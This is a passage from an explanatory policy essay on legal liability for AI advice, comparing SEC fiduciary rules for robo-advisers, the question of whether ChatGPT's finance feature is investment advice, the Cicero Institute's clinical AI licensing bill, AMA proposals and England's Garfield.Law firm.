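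Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. The SEC found that Schwab's own data showed clients would make less money with that much cash, at the same level of risk, under most market conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports the SEC's allegation that Schwab set the amount to make up for charging no fee.

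A hypothetical client has $100,000 in the service, with 10 percent in cash. If the cash earns 0.5 percent and comparable investments earn 5 percent, the client gives up $450 a year. A competitor that charged 0.25 percent and kept everything invested would cost $250 a year.

In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges without admitting or denying them, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). About $52 million was profits and interest and the rest was a civil penalty, but the whole sum was meant for harmed clients. California's settlement with Carbon Health, by contrast, provided no restitution for patients. The SEC also did not have to prove who really controlled the advice, because the subsidiaries were registered advisers and owed the duty directly.

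The Schwab case is weaker evidence about careless advice, because the SEC accused the firm of misleading clients about a conflict of interest. In 2023, the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million in a case closer to a software failure. Coding errors had caused some clients to lose tax savings, but those charges also focused on what Betterment had told clients. It is less clear how the SEC would judge an automated adviser that was honest about its methods but gave bad advice.

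### What a contract can't take away

An adviser and client can narrow their relationship, for instance by agreeing on a single retirement plan with no monitoring afterward. But the Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. The SEC's 2019 interpretation also rejects blanket waivers of all conflicts of interest and statements that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Releases Final Interpretation of Standard of Conduct* adds waivers of any specific obligation under the Act to the list of rejected terms.

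The SEC is also suspicious of hedge clauses, contract terms that limit an adviser's liability. In 2019 it withdrew a more tolerant staff letter from 2007. It said that a contract with an ordinary investor could rarely, if ever, lawfully include a clause that purports to remove rights the investor can't legally give up. Even if no court would enforce the clause, a client who reads it may wrongly conclude that suing is pointless.

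The SEC applied this rule to Global Predictions, which agreed in March 2024 to pay $175,000 to settle charges that it had put an improper hedge clause in its contract and had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." Utah, by contrast, had to ask Doctronic to drop its malpractice disclaimer and lift the $200 liability cap for prescription renewals.

The Investment Advisers Act does less to compensate clients than malpractice law does for patients, who can sue for the full injury. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* that clients can't sue for damages under the Act, though they can cancel an unlawful contract and recover their fees. A client who pays $300 for advice and loses $50,000 by following it could recover at most the $300 under the Act. The client has to seek the rest under state law, often in arbitration, or hope that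 the SEC takes the case.

### Newsletters and brokers

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications that circulate generally and regularly. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from selling stock newsletters after revoking his company's registration. Lowe had criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. The Supreme Court still ruled for him because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. The Court reasoned that the Act regulates the kind of relationship created by advice that responds to a particular client's needs. *Capital Gains* had also involved a newsletter, but the Court did not decide there whether the exclusion applied, and the SEC did not accuse Lowe of promoting shares he owned.

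State law can make the same distinction more directly. According to the exam-preparation site CertFuel, the model state securities act excludes publishers only if they don't base their advice on each client's situation.

Brokers have their own exclusion, which applies if their advice is "solely incidental" to handling trades and they receive no special compensation for it. Morgan Lewis' *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* notes that the SEC clarified the phrase "solely incidental" in 2019. A broker who recommends a security to an ordinary customer must still follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, but generally has no continuing duty to monitor the account.

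### Is ChatGPT an investment adviser?

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but can't change the accounts. OpenAI adds that the service is "not a replacement for professional financial advice."

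Suppose a 58-year-old ChatGPT subscriber has 70 percent of her retirement savings in her employer's stock. She connects her accounts and asks ChatGPT what to do, and it tells her to sell half the stock and buy two particular funds.

OpenAI would have trouble using the publisher exclusion, because ChatGPT wrote the answer for her alone and based it on her accounts. It isn't a broker either. The advice clearly concerns securities, unlike OpenAI's published example, in which ChatGPT suggests spending less on restaurants and shopping. OpenAI could argue that investment advice is a tiny part of its business. But under its 1987 guidance, the SEC's staff considers whether a company gives specific advice more than rarely, and OpenAI says over 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other financial matters.

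Compensation is more open to dispute. The subscriber pays for a general assistant that also writes emails and code, so OpenAI could deny that she is paying for investment advice. The 1987 guidance makes this argument difficult because it counts a fee for a package of services as compensation if the package includes advice.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI is compensated for advising free users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions carry advertising. OpenAI hopes to offer the finance feature to everyone, and it has not said whether data from connected accounts would affect which ads people see. The SEC's staff don't require compensation to come from the client, so advertising revenue might count. Schwab's service is a partial precedent. It was subject to the Act even though it didn't charge for advice, but Schwab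 had registered and earned money directly from clients' cash.

| Service | Is the company probably an investment adviser? |
|---|---|
| Newsletter with the same stock picks for every reader | No, if it is a genuine and regular publication |
| Broker's app that suggests trades at no extra charge | No, but Regulation Best Interest applies |
| Paid chatbot that tells one user which funds to buy | Yes |
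| The same chatbot, free with advertising | Arguable |
| Chatbot that only helps with a household budget | No, because a budget is not a security |

OpenAI's disclaimer would help little with the paid chatbot, because the definition of an investment adviser depends mainly on what the company does. The First Amendment is a more serious defense. In *Lowe*, three justices would have protected the newsletters as free speech, but they also thought that someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and gives advice for that client's circumstances is practicing a profession. That reasoning favors the SEC in the case of the 58-year-old.

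### Warnings, letters and no chatbot case

As of early December 2026, neither the SEC nor any state appears to have publicly brought a case accusing a general chatbot's owner of giving investment advice without registering. Regulators have mostly addressed companies that already accept the duty. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, consider registered firms to have the same obligations when they use AI. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, said in February 2026 that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable," according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). In October, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that the division's director had told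 advisers not to wait for guidance on AI.

The SEC's AI enforcement has concentrated on deception. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) describes 2025 actions involving a public company that exaggerated how advanced its AI was and a shopping app founder who overstated how much of the app was automated. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief is looking for frauds that use AI to fool social media users and for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI.

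Some members of Congress want the SEC to decide who owes the duty. Foster and Sherman (2026), two House Democrats, led a June letter to the SEC about brokerages that let customers connect other companies' AI agents to trade for them. The brokerages disclose that they don't supervise or audit the agents. Foster and Sherman asked when an agent's developer would have to register as an adviser, and whether the people who control the agent would owe users a fiduciary duty. They set a deadline of July 31. In an August 13 blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply.

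This arrangement could recreate the gap that the two-company model leaves in medicine. The broker can say it only carried out the trade, and the developer can say it only supplied a tool. Investment law deals with this better if the developer is itself an adviser, because the developer then owes the duty no matter which company holds the account, although someone still has to enforce it.

California may be the first to try. Its new Business and Consumer Services Agency includes the state's financial regulator. The agency's secretary, Rohit Chopra, says in *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians* (2026) that it brings dozens of boards and departments together to improve enforcement. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) reports that the agency will investigate whether companies use AI and chatbots in ways that undermine bans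 on unlicensed activity. In November, Chopra said that licensing rules have "no AI exception" and that the agency was considering going to court, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). His examples were medicine and banking, and the article does not name a target.

### What medicine and law could borrow

States could extend the ban on waiving the duty to medicine and law without changing who may hold a license, by voiding any contract term that frees an AI company from liability for careless medical or legal advice. The rule on conflicts would also suit Lotus, whose sponsors pay for care that patients get free. Lotus would have to disclose to patients or remove any influence sponsors had on its recommendations. But knowing how the company earns money doesn't enable a patient to tell whether a diagnosis is careless.

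Schwab and others sold cheap robo-adviser services while owing a fiduciary duty, which is good evidence against the objection critics could raise that the duty would make free or cheap advice too expensive to offer. But a robo-adviser typically chooses from a fairly small set of portfolios that its owner can test in advance, while a chatbot can discuss any security or any illness. Foster and Sherman warn that such systems' output is hard to reproduce and audit. OpenAI had finance professionals grade ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and the default model for its finance feature scored 79 out of 100. Such testing would help a company show that it took care, though a benchmark score doesn't establish that a particular answer was good enough.

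Financial harm is also easier to measure than medical harm. If a chatbot persuades a client to put $40,000 into one stock, and the investment falls to $24,000 while a suitable fund would have grown to $42,000, the loss is $18,000. The client must still show that the advice was careless, not just unlucky. A patient whose cancer an AI missed has to prove how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped, which usually takes expert testimony about that patient. A regulator could use account records to divide the Schwab money among thousands of clients, but it couldn't do the same with compensation for missed diagnoses.

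The largest obstacle to extending this approach to medicine and law is the ban on corporate practice. Congress never required an investment adviser to be a natural person, so the SEC could apply the existing duty to robo-advisers without a new kind of license. For doctors and lawyers, most states would first have to either let a company hold the license, as some proposals for clinical AI would, or impose the professional's duty on an unlicensed company.

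## Proposals to license clinical AI: the Cicero bill and the AMA framework

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, wants states to let a company hold a health care license for its AI. Its model bill would make that company the patient's provider and make it directly subject to the professional duty of care, much as securities law places a fiduciary duty on an investment adviser. The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects licensing AI to practice medicine. In October 2026 it proposed authorizing AI for specific clinical functions and dividing responsibility among everyone involved.

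The Cicero Institute published version 2.0 of its bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August and version 2.1 on September 25. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay on a physician's blog, describes the same main terms in version 2.1. The bill calls the new kind of company an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider," or AI provider for short.

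### Which services would need a license

Whether a company needs the license depends on how much the AI does without a professional and how serious the patient's condition is.

| AI's role | Invented example | License required? |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Explains what high blood pressure is | Never |
| Advisory | Suggests that a patient has a sinus infection and lists treatments | Only for critical or urgent conditions, if people rely on it in place of a professional's judgment |
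| Supervised autonomous | Prescribes a blood pressure drug while a doctor can intervene | Yes, except for preventive care without orders for drugs, tests or devices |
| Fully autonomous | Diagnoses and prescribes with no doctor on the case | Always |

Licensed services in the last two rows could order tests and prescribe drugs, though not controlled ones such as Adderall.

The exemption for advisory AI undercuts one of the Cicero Institute's main arguments. Its summary for legislators, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, says that consumer apps are "flooding the market with zero oversight" and that the bill will fix this. But an app that discusses a user's migraines and suggests medicines gives advice about a condition that isn't critical, so its owner would need neither a license nor malpractice insurance. The bill's clause on professional duty covers only licensed companies. Doctronic's free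 tool could probably stay outside the system as long as it leaves decisions to the user. An exempt company may apply for a license voluntarily, which could help it get paid by insurers, but many apps don't bill insurers.

### Ninety days to decide

A company would get its license in these steps:

1. It applies, shows that it has malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000, and names a licensed physician as medical director if its AI will act autonomously. The state has 30 days to identify anything missing. After that, the application counts as complete.
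2. The state has another 90 days to grant or deny the license, or 120 if an ethics board has to review the company's data collection.
3. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once one of its officials swears that it meets the minimum requirements.
4. An ordinary provisional license lasts at least two years, unless the state approves an early promotion. During this period the state may limit where the company operates or how many patients it treats, and may require doctors to confirm the AI's decisions.
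5. The company gets a full license when its AI performs at least as well as human professionals and meets the state's other safety benchmarks.

An AI service could therefore start treating patients about four months after applying, without any official's approval. The automatic license lasts only 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first. The institute reasonably wants to prevent officials from blocking applications by ignoring them, but it would be safer to let the company ask a court to order a decision.

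The state's limits on patient numbers would also not apply to a consenting patient who lives in a federal shortage area, has a severe illness or can't get timely care from a human clinician, if a physician attests to this. The bill doesn't stop the company's own medical director from signing the attestation. If a state wanted to begin with 250 patients, as Utah did with Doctronic, most of a rural county could soon qualify for the exception. The state could still require doctors to review the AI's decisions.

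The performance standard is that of a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. AI can plausibly meet it, since Microsoft's system far outperformed generalist physicians on simulated cases. But the bill makes strict benchmarks hard to adopt. Two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board must approve any benchmark that materially restricts what AI providers may do or makes it harder to enter the market. The state must also find that the benchmark is the least restrictive way to address a documented risk to patients.

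Four of the nine members are clinicians, one represents the public, and four have expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. A benchmark needs six votes, so any four members can block it. The governor can remove members at any time without giving a reason.

### What the company would owe its patients

Under the Cicero bill, when a patient reasonably relies on a licensed AI provider, the company would have a provider-patient relationship, including a professional duty and civil liability. This is the bill's best feature because a patient injured by a fully autonomous service would know whom to sue and would not have to prove that a doctor-owned practice was a sham.

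The bill waives the corporate practice ban only so that the company can hold the license and bill for its AI. The company still may not control the judgment of human clinicians, so it might need a separate professional corporation (PC) to employ any doctors who supervise the AI. A fully autonomous service would not need one, which gives companies another reason to remove the doctors.

The AI provider would also owe patients a duty of loyalty and could not show them advertisements during an encounter, so Lotus would have to keep its sponsors out of the consultation. The duty is weaker for referrals. A company could recommend its own pharmacy if it disclosed the connection and the pharmacy had a verifiable advantage for the patient, such as convenience.

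Some of the other protections have gaps:

- **Standard of care:** Suppose an AI normally finds 95 percent of a certain type of early tumor, while competent radiologists find 70 percent. If a careless software update makes the AI miss one, the company can argue that a prudent radiologist might have missed it too. The patient would do better to argue that the company was negligent in testing its update.
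- **Insurance:** The bill gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example, which is a common policy for one doctor. A service with two million patients that seriously injured one in 200,000 would face ten claims. At $1 million each, they would exceed the policy by $7 million. The bill does tell companies to account for the number of patients, so a state could insist on more.
- **Records:** Companies must keep each version of their software's logic for two years so that the state can replay a decision. But the rule exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which may be the part that made the mistake.

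During the provisional period, the bill caps noneconomic damages, which compensate for losses without a price, such as pain and disability. Each state would choose the amount. With a cap of $250,000, a retired woman whose injury caused $100,000 in medical bills and $900,000 in pain and disability would receive $350,000. Someone who lost $1 million in wages would receive all of it, because economic damages have no cap. The company loses the cap if it was grossly negligent. Many states already cap noneconomic damages in suits against doctors. In those states, AI companies would get special treatment only if their cap were lower than the one for doctors.

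The medical director oversees the AI's safety protocols, but the position "does not create per-se professional liability" for its outputs. Nonalgorithmic describes this physician as shielded from the decision. That slightly overstates the protection, since a patient could still try to prove that the director personally approved a dangerous protocol. The protection is reasonable when the company carries the duty, and fairer than making Doctronic's named doctor answer for prescriptions they never saw. A more serious problem is that the bill doesn't stop the company from dismissing a director who objects, so the director could become as dependent on the company as the owner of a captive PC is on its management company.

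### Only one agency could intervene

The head of the state's licensing agency would have exclusive authority to license and discipline AI providers. The institute's summary says that "the Medical Board" would verify safety data before a company got full access, but version 2.0 gives that decision to the agency head. The medical board could not discipline the company or make rules restricting the use of its services.

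The medical board would keep its authority over doctors' independent conduct, but a doctor could dispute what that includes. For example, the board might find it unprofessional for a doctor supervising a licensed AI to approve 500 of its decisions a day without reading them. The doctor could reply that the bill forbids other boards to restrict reliance on a licensed AI provider, and that punishing the approvals would do so. Legislators should settle this before adopting the bill, because the supervising doctor is the main safeguard in a supervised service.

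### Iowa, Idaho and the second version

The Cicero Institute published the first version, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill*, in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that lawmakers introduced early versions of the bill in Iowa and Idaho that year and that neither state passed one.

Under the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, an 11-member board would have granted and revoked licenses. Version 2.0 makes the board advisory and gives its licensing power to the head of the agency. A single official can act faster in an emergency, but no panel of clinicians could stop that official from approving a weak application.

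The institute also made it harder to restrict AI providers. Version 2.0 extends the two-thirds requirement, which applied only to rules in Iowa's bill, to benchmarks and general licensing conditions. But version 2.0 also requires licenses for more services. It covers supervised AI that treats minor short-term illnesses, such as an ear infection, and Iowa's wording apparently did not.

Montana may be next, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers. The bill has also reached the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative legislators that circulates model laws. ALEC's draft *Clinical AI Services Act* has much the same wording as version 2.0, but the draft would become official policy only if the group's board approved it.

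### The AMA licenses a function, not a provider

Doctors began organizing against the bill soon after it appeared. In March, AMA members submitted *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which cited the bill and proposed model legislation to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers." According to the AMA, delegates at its annual meeting adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be licensed as one.

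The governance framework that the AMA published on October 13 is more accommodating, since it covers AI that takes over clinical functions. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that it is guided by four questions, which cover the tasks an AI may perform, the situations in which it may perform them, and who is accountable for what it does. An AI must be given authority on the basis of evidence, and it keeps that authority only if it continues to perform well.

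The framework uses the word "licensure," but Nonalgorithmic points out that a footnote defines it as authorization "to operate in a defined clinical capacity," not to practice medicine. For instance, an AI might get permission to adjust insulin doses for adults with stable type 2 diabetes, but permission to treat diabetes in pregnancy would require separate evidence.

This difference is smaller than it appears because the Cicero bill also limits each license to uses for which the company has validated its AI. The same insulin service could therefore exist under either plan. The plans differ more on who is responsible for mistakes. According to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, the AMA's liability brief of October 29 sets out how the parties should share responsibility for failures. As Nonalgorithmic quotes it, the brief considers each party's "authority, access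 to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm." Under the brief, developers are responsible for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

| | Cicero bill | AMA proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The licensed company | Developer, health system and physician, each for what it controls |
| Who sets the standard? | The licensing agency, with a two-thirds board vote for restrictive benchmarks | Clinical evidence decides what the AI may do, but the framework is not binding |
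| Who pays an injured patient? | The company and its insurer, with a cap on some damages at first | The parties responsible, each according to its role |
| Who can stop the service? | The licensing agency, but no other state board | Presumably whoever authorized the function, if performance falls |

The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but its principle is sound. A doctor at Lotus with 2.4 minutes per case can't exercise much judgment, so the company that sets the pace should be responsible for most of what the doctor misses.

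Shared responsibility can leave a patient unable to collect full compensation. Suppose a hospital uses AI to answer patients' messages at night. The developer's latest update makes the AI worse at recognizing heart attacks in women, the hospital installs it without testing, and the doctor on duty sees only a summary that mentions heartburn. A patient suffers $1 million of harm, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 35 percent to the hospital and 5 percent to the doctor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient loses $600,000 if the developer is bankrupt.

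If the hospital held a Cicero license for the service, the patient could claim the whole loss from the hospital, except where damages are capped. A state could combine the two approaches by making the deployer pay the patient first and letting it recover the developer's share afterward. The patient would then need to sue only one defendant, and the developer would still have a reason to test its updates.

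### Shortages, nurses and the cost of waiting

The Cicero Institute bases its case for the bill on shortages of care. Rural hospitals are closing, patients wait months for specialists, and the institute argues that these delays are harming people now. Licensed AI could handle routine diagnosis and screening, freeing doctors for complicated cases. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, the institute's memo for companies and investors, emphasizes other benefits, including legal certainty and a way to bill for the service.

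Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a researcher, Bergman, who argues that AI working with little or no supervision is the only way to expand capacity. Bergman says AI that merely assists doctors can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

The arithmetic doesn't support such a strong claim. The United States has roughly a million practicing doctors, so a tool that let each of them treat 10 percent more patients would add the equivalent of 100,000 doctors. But that capacity would be added where doctors already practice. The case for autonomous AI is strongest in places that lack doctors, because some patients there would otherwise get no care at all.

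The Montana Nurses Association fears that the bill would make those shortages permanent. Its chief executive, Vicky Byrd, told AFT that the bill would give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing." Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if hospitals give that work to AI. These are serious objections, since a rural hospital that closes its clinic can't quickly reopen it if the AI company leaves. The bill would require AI providers to plan for a shutdown and to transfer their records within 72 hours, but it can't make them supply a replacement doctor.

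Massey also described a patient whose dementia had advanced further than anyone had recognized. At an in-person visit he realized the patient had missed several appointments, and he arranged closer follow-up. Software could easily have flagged the missed appointments. Getting a confused patient to come back and finding support at home are harder to automate. An AI provider with no local staff would have to refer such patients to someone who can do both.

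Two of Massey's other objections are weaker. He said no one would be accountable for an AI's mistakes, but the bill makes the company liable and requires insurance. He also predicted that AI would be "supercharged to get the most money out of every patient interaction." For state programs, the bill generally forbids paying per service and prefers payment for results or a fixed sum per patient. That removes the incentive he describes but can encourage too little care. A company paid $20 a month per patient loses money on every extra test, so the state would have to watch for missed diagnoses more than for unnecessary care.

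### Can a state license replace federal device review?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, such as scalpels, while states regulate the practice of medicine, such as surgery. Software that diagnoses patients and prescribes for them could fall into both categories.

The bill describes autonomous AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device" and offers three classes of license. Class A covers services that don't rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers AI that the FDA has already cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis. The institute's memo tells investors that they could deploy clinical AI without waiting years for the FDA.

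The bill compares Class A services to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. The comparison has some legal support. A federal court in Texas considered such tests professional services, so in March 2025 it struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated them as devices. But a separate federal law already governs laboratories, and AI providers have no equivalent. Congress also evidently thinks medical software can be a device, since it exempted certain kinds in 2016. One exemption covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons for them. An AI that treats patients without a doctor would not qualify.

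A state can't change the federal definition of a device by calling the software a provider. The bill partly reflects this limit, because it doesn't authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits. A Class A license would protect a company against a state charge of unlicensed practice but not against FDA enforcement. The company might still operate for years if the FDA chose not to act, as the agency has signaled in Utah. It could then lose its business when the agency's policy changed.

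Prescriptions raise a similar problem. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law," and an AI provider could argue that its state license satisfies this. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner only if it had both state authorization and FDA approval or clearance, so its sponsor evidently didn't think a state license was enough.

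Requiring both FDA and state review makes sense because they can catch different problems. The FDA can examine the software once for the whole country, while a state can check whether a particular company answers complaints and sends urgent cases to a hospital. The AMA supports FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to its risk. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that some AI companies would prefer a single national license to 50 state ones.

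An academic proposal in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* would also reduce the duplication. An AI would have to pass something like a national board examination and then a supervised pilot. State medical boards would handle discipline, and a federal body would harmonize their standards. Unlike the Cicero bill, this proposal would keep the state boards involved, and they are the regulators with the most experience of careless treatment.

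### Garfield.Law: a licensed firm with named solicitors

England already has a working example in legal services. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a former litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the firm. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the AI drafts a polite reminder (£2 at launch), then a formal demand and, if necessary, the court papers.

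The regulator accepted the firm on these terms:

- The AI takes no step without the client's approval.
- It doesn't propose case law, so it shouldn't produce invented citations like the one in Dela Torre's papers.
- The firm must check the quality of the work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.
- Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the AI produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms.

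England can do this without a friendly owner because it licenses law firms as well as lawyers and allows non-lawyers to own them. The regulator can shut down a firm and discipline its solicitors. Under the Cicero bill, a state could shut down the firm, but no doctor would automatically answer for the AI's decisions.

Young planned to check all the AI's work at first and move to samples later. That resembles Utah's plan for Doctronic, except that Garfield's solicitors stay answerable to their regulator for letters they haven't read. They therefore have good reason to choose the sample carefully and to stop the system if it starts making mistakes.

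There is still little public evidence of how well the firm performs. Computer Weekly reported a court win in 2026, but one win doesn't show how often the solicitors have to correct the AI. Debt claims are also much easier than medicine. The main documents are usually a contract and an invoice. A lost claim costs the client at most £10,000 plus fees, while a missed heart attack can be fatal.

States could still borrow the combination of a licensed company and a named professional. The company would remain liable for the AI's mistakes, but states could amend the Cicero bill to give the medical director the power to halt the AI, bar the company from firing a director for using that power, and let the medical board discipline a director who ignores clear signs of danger.
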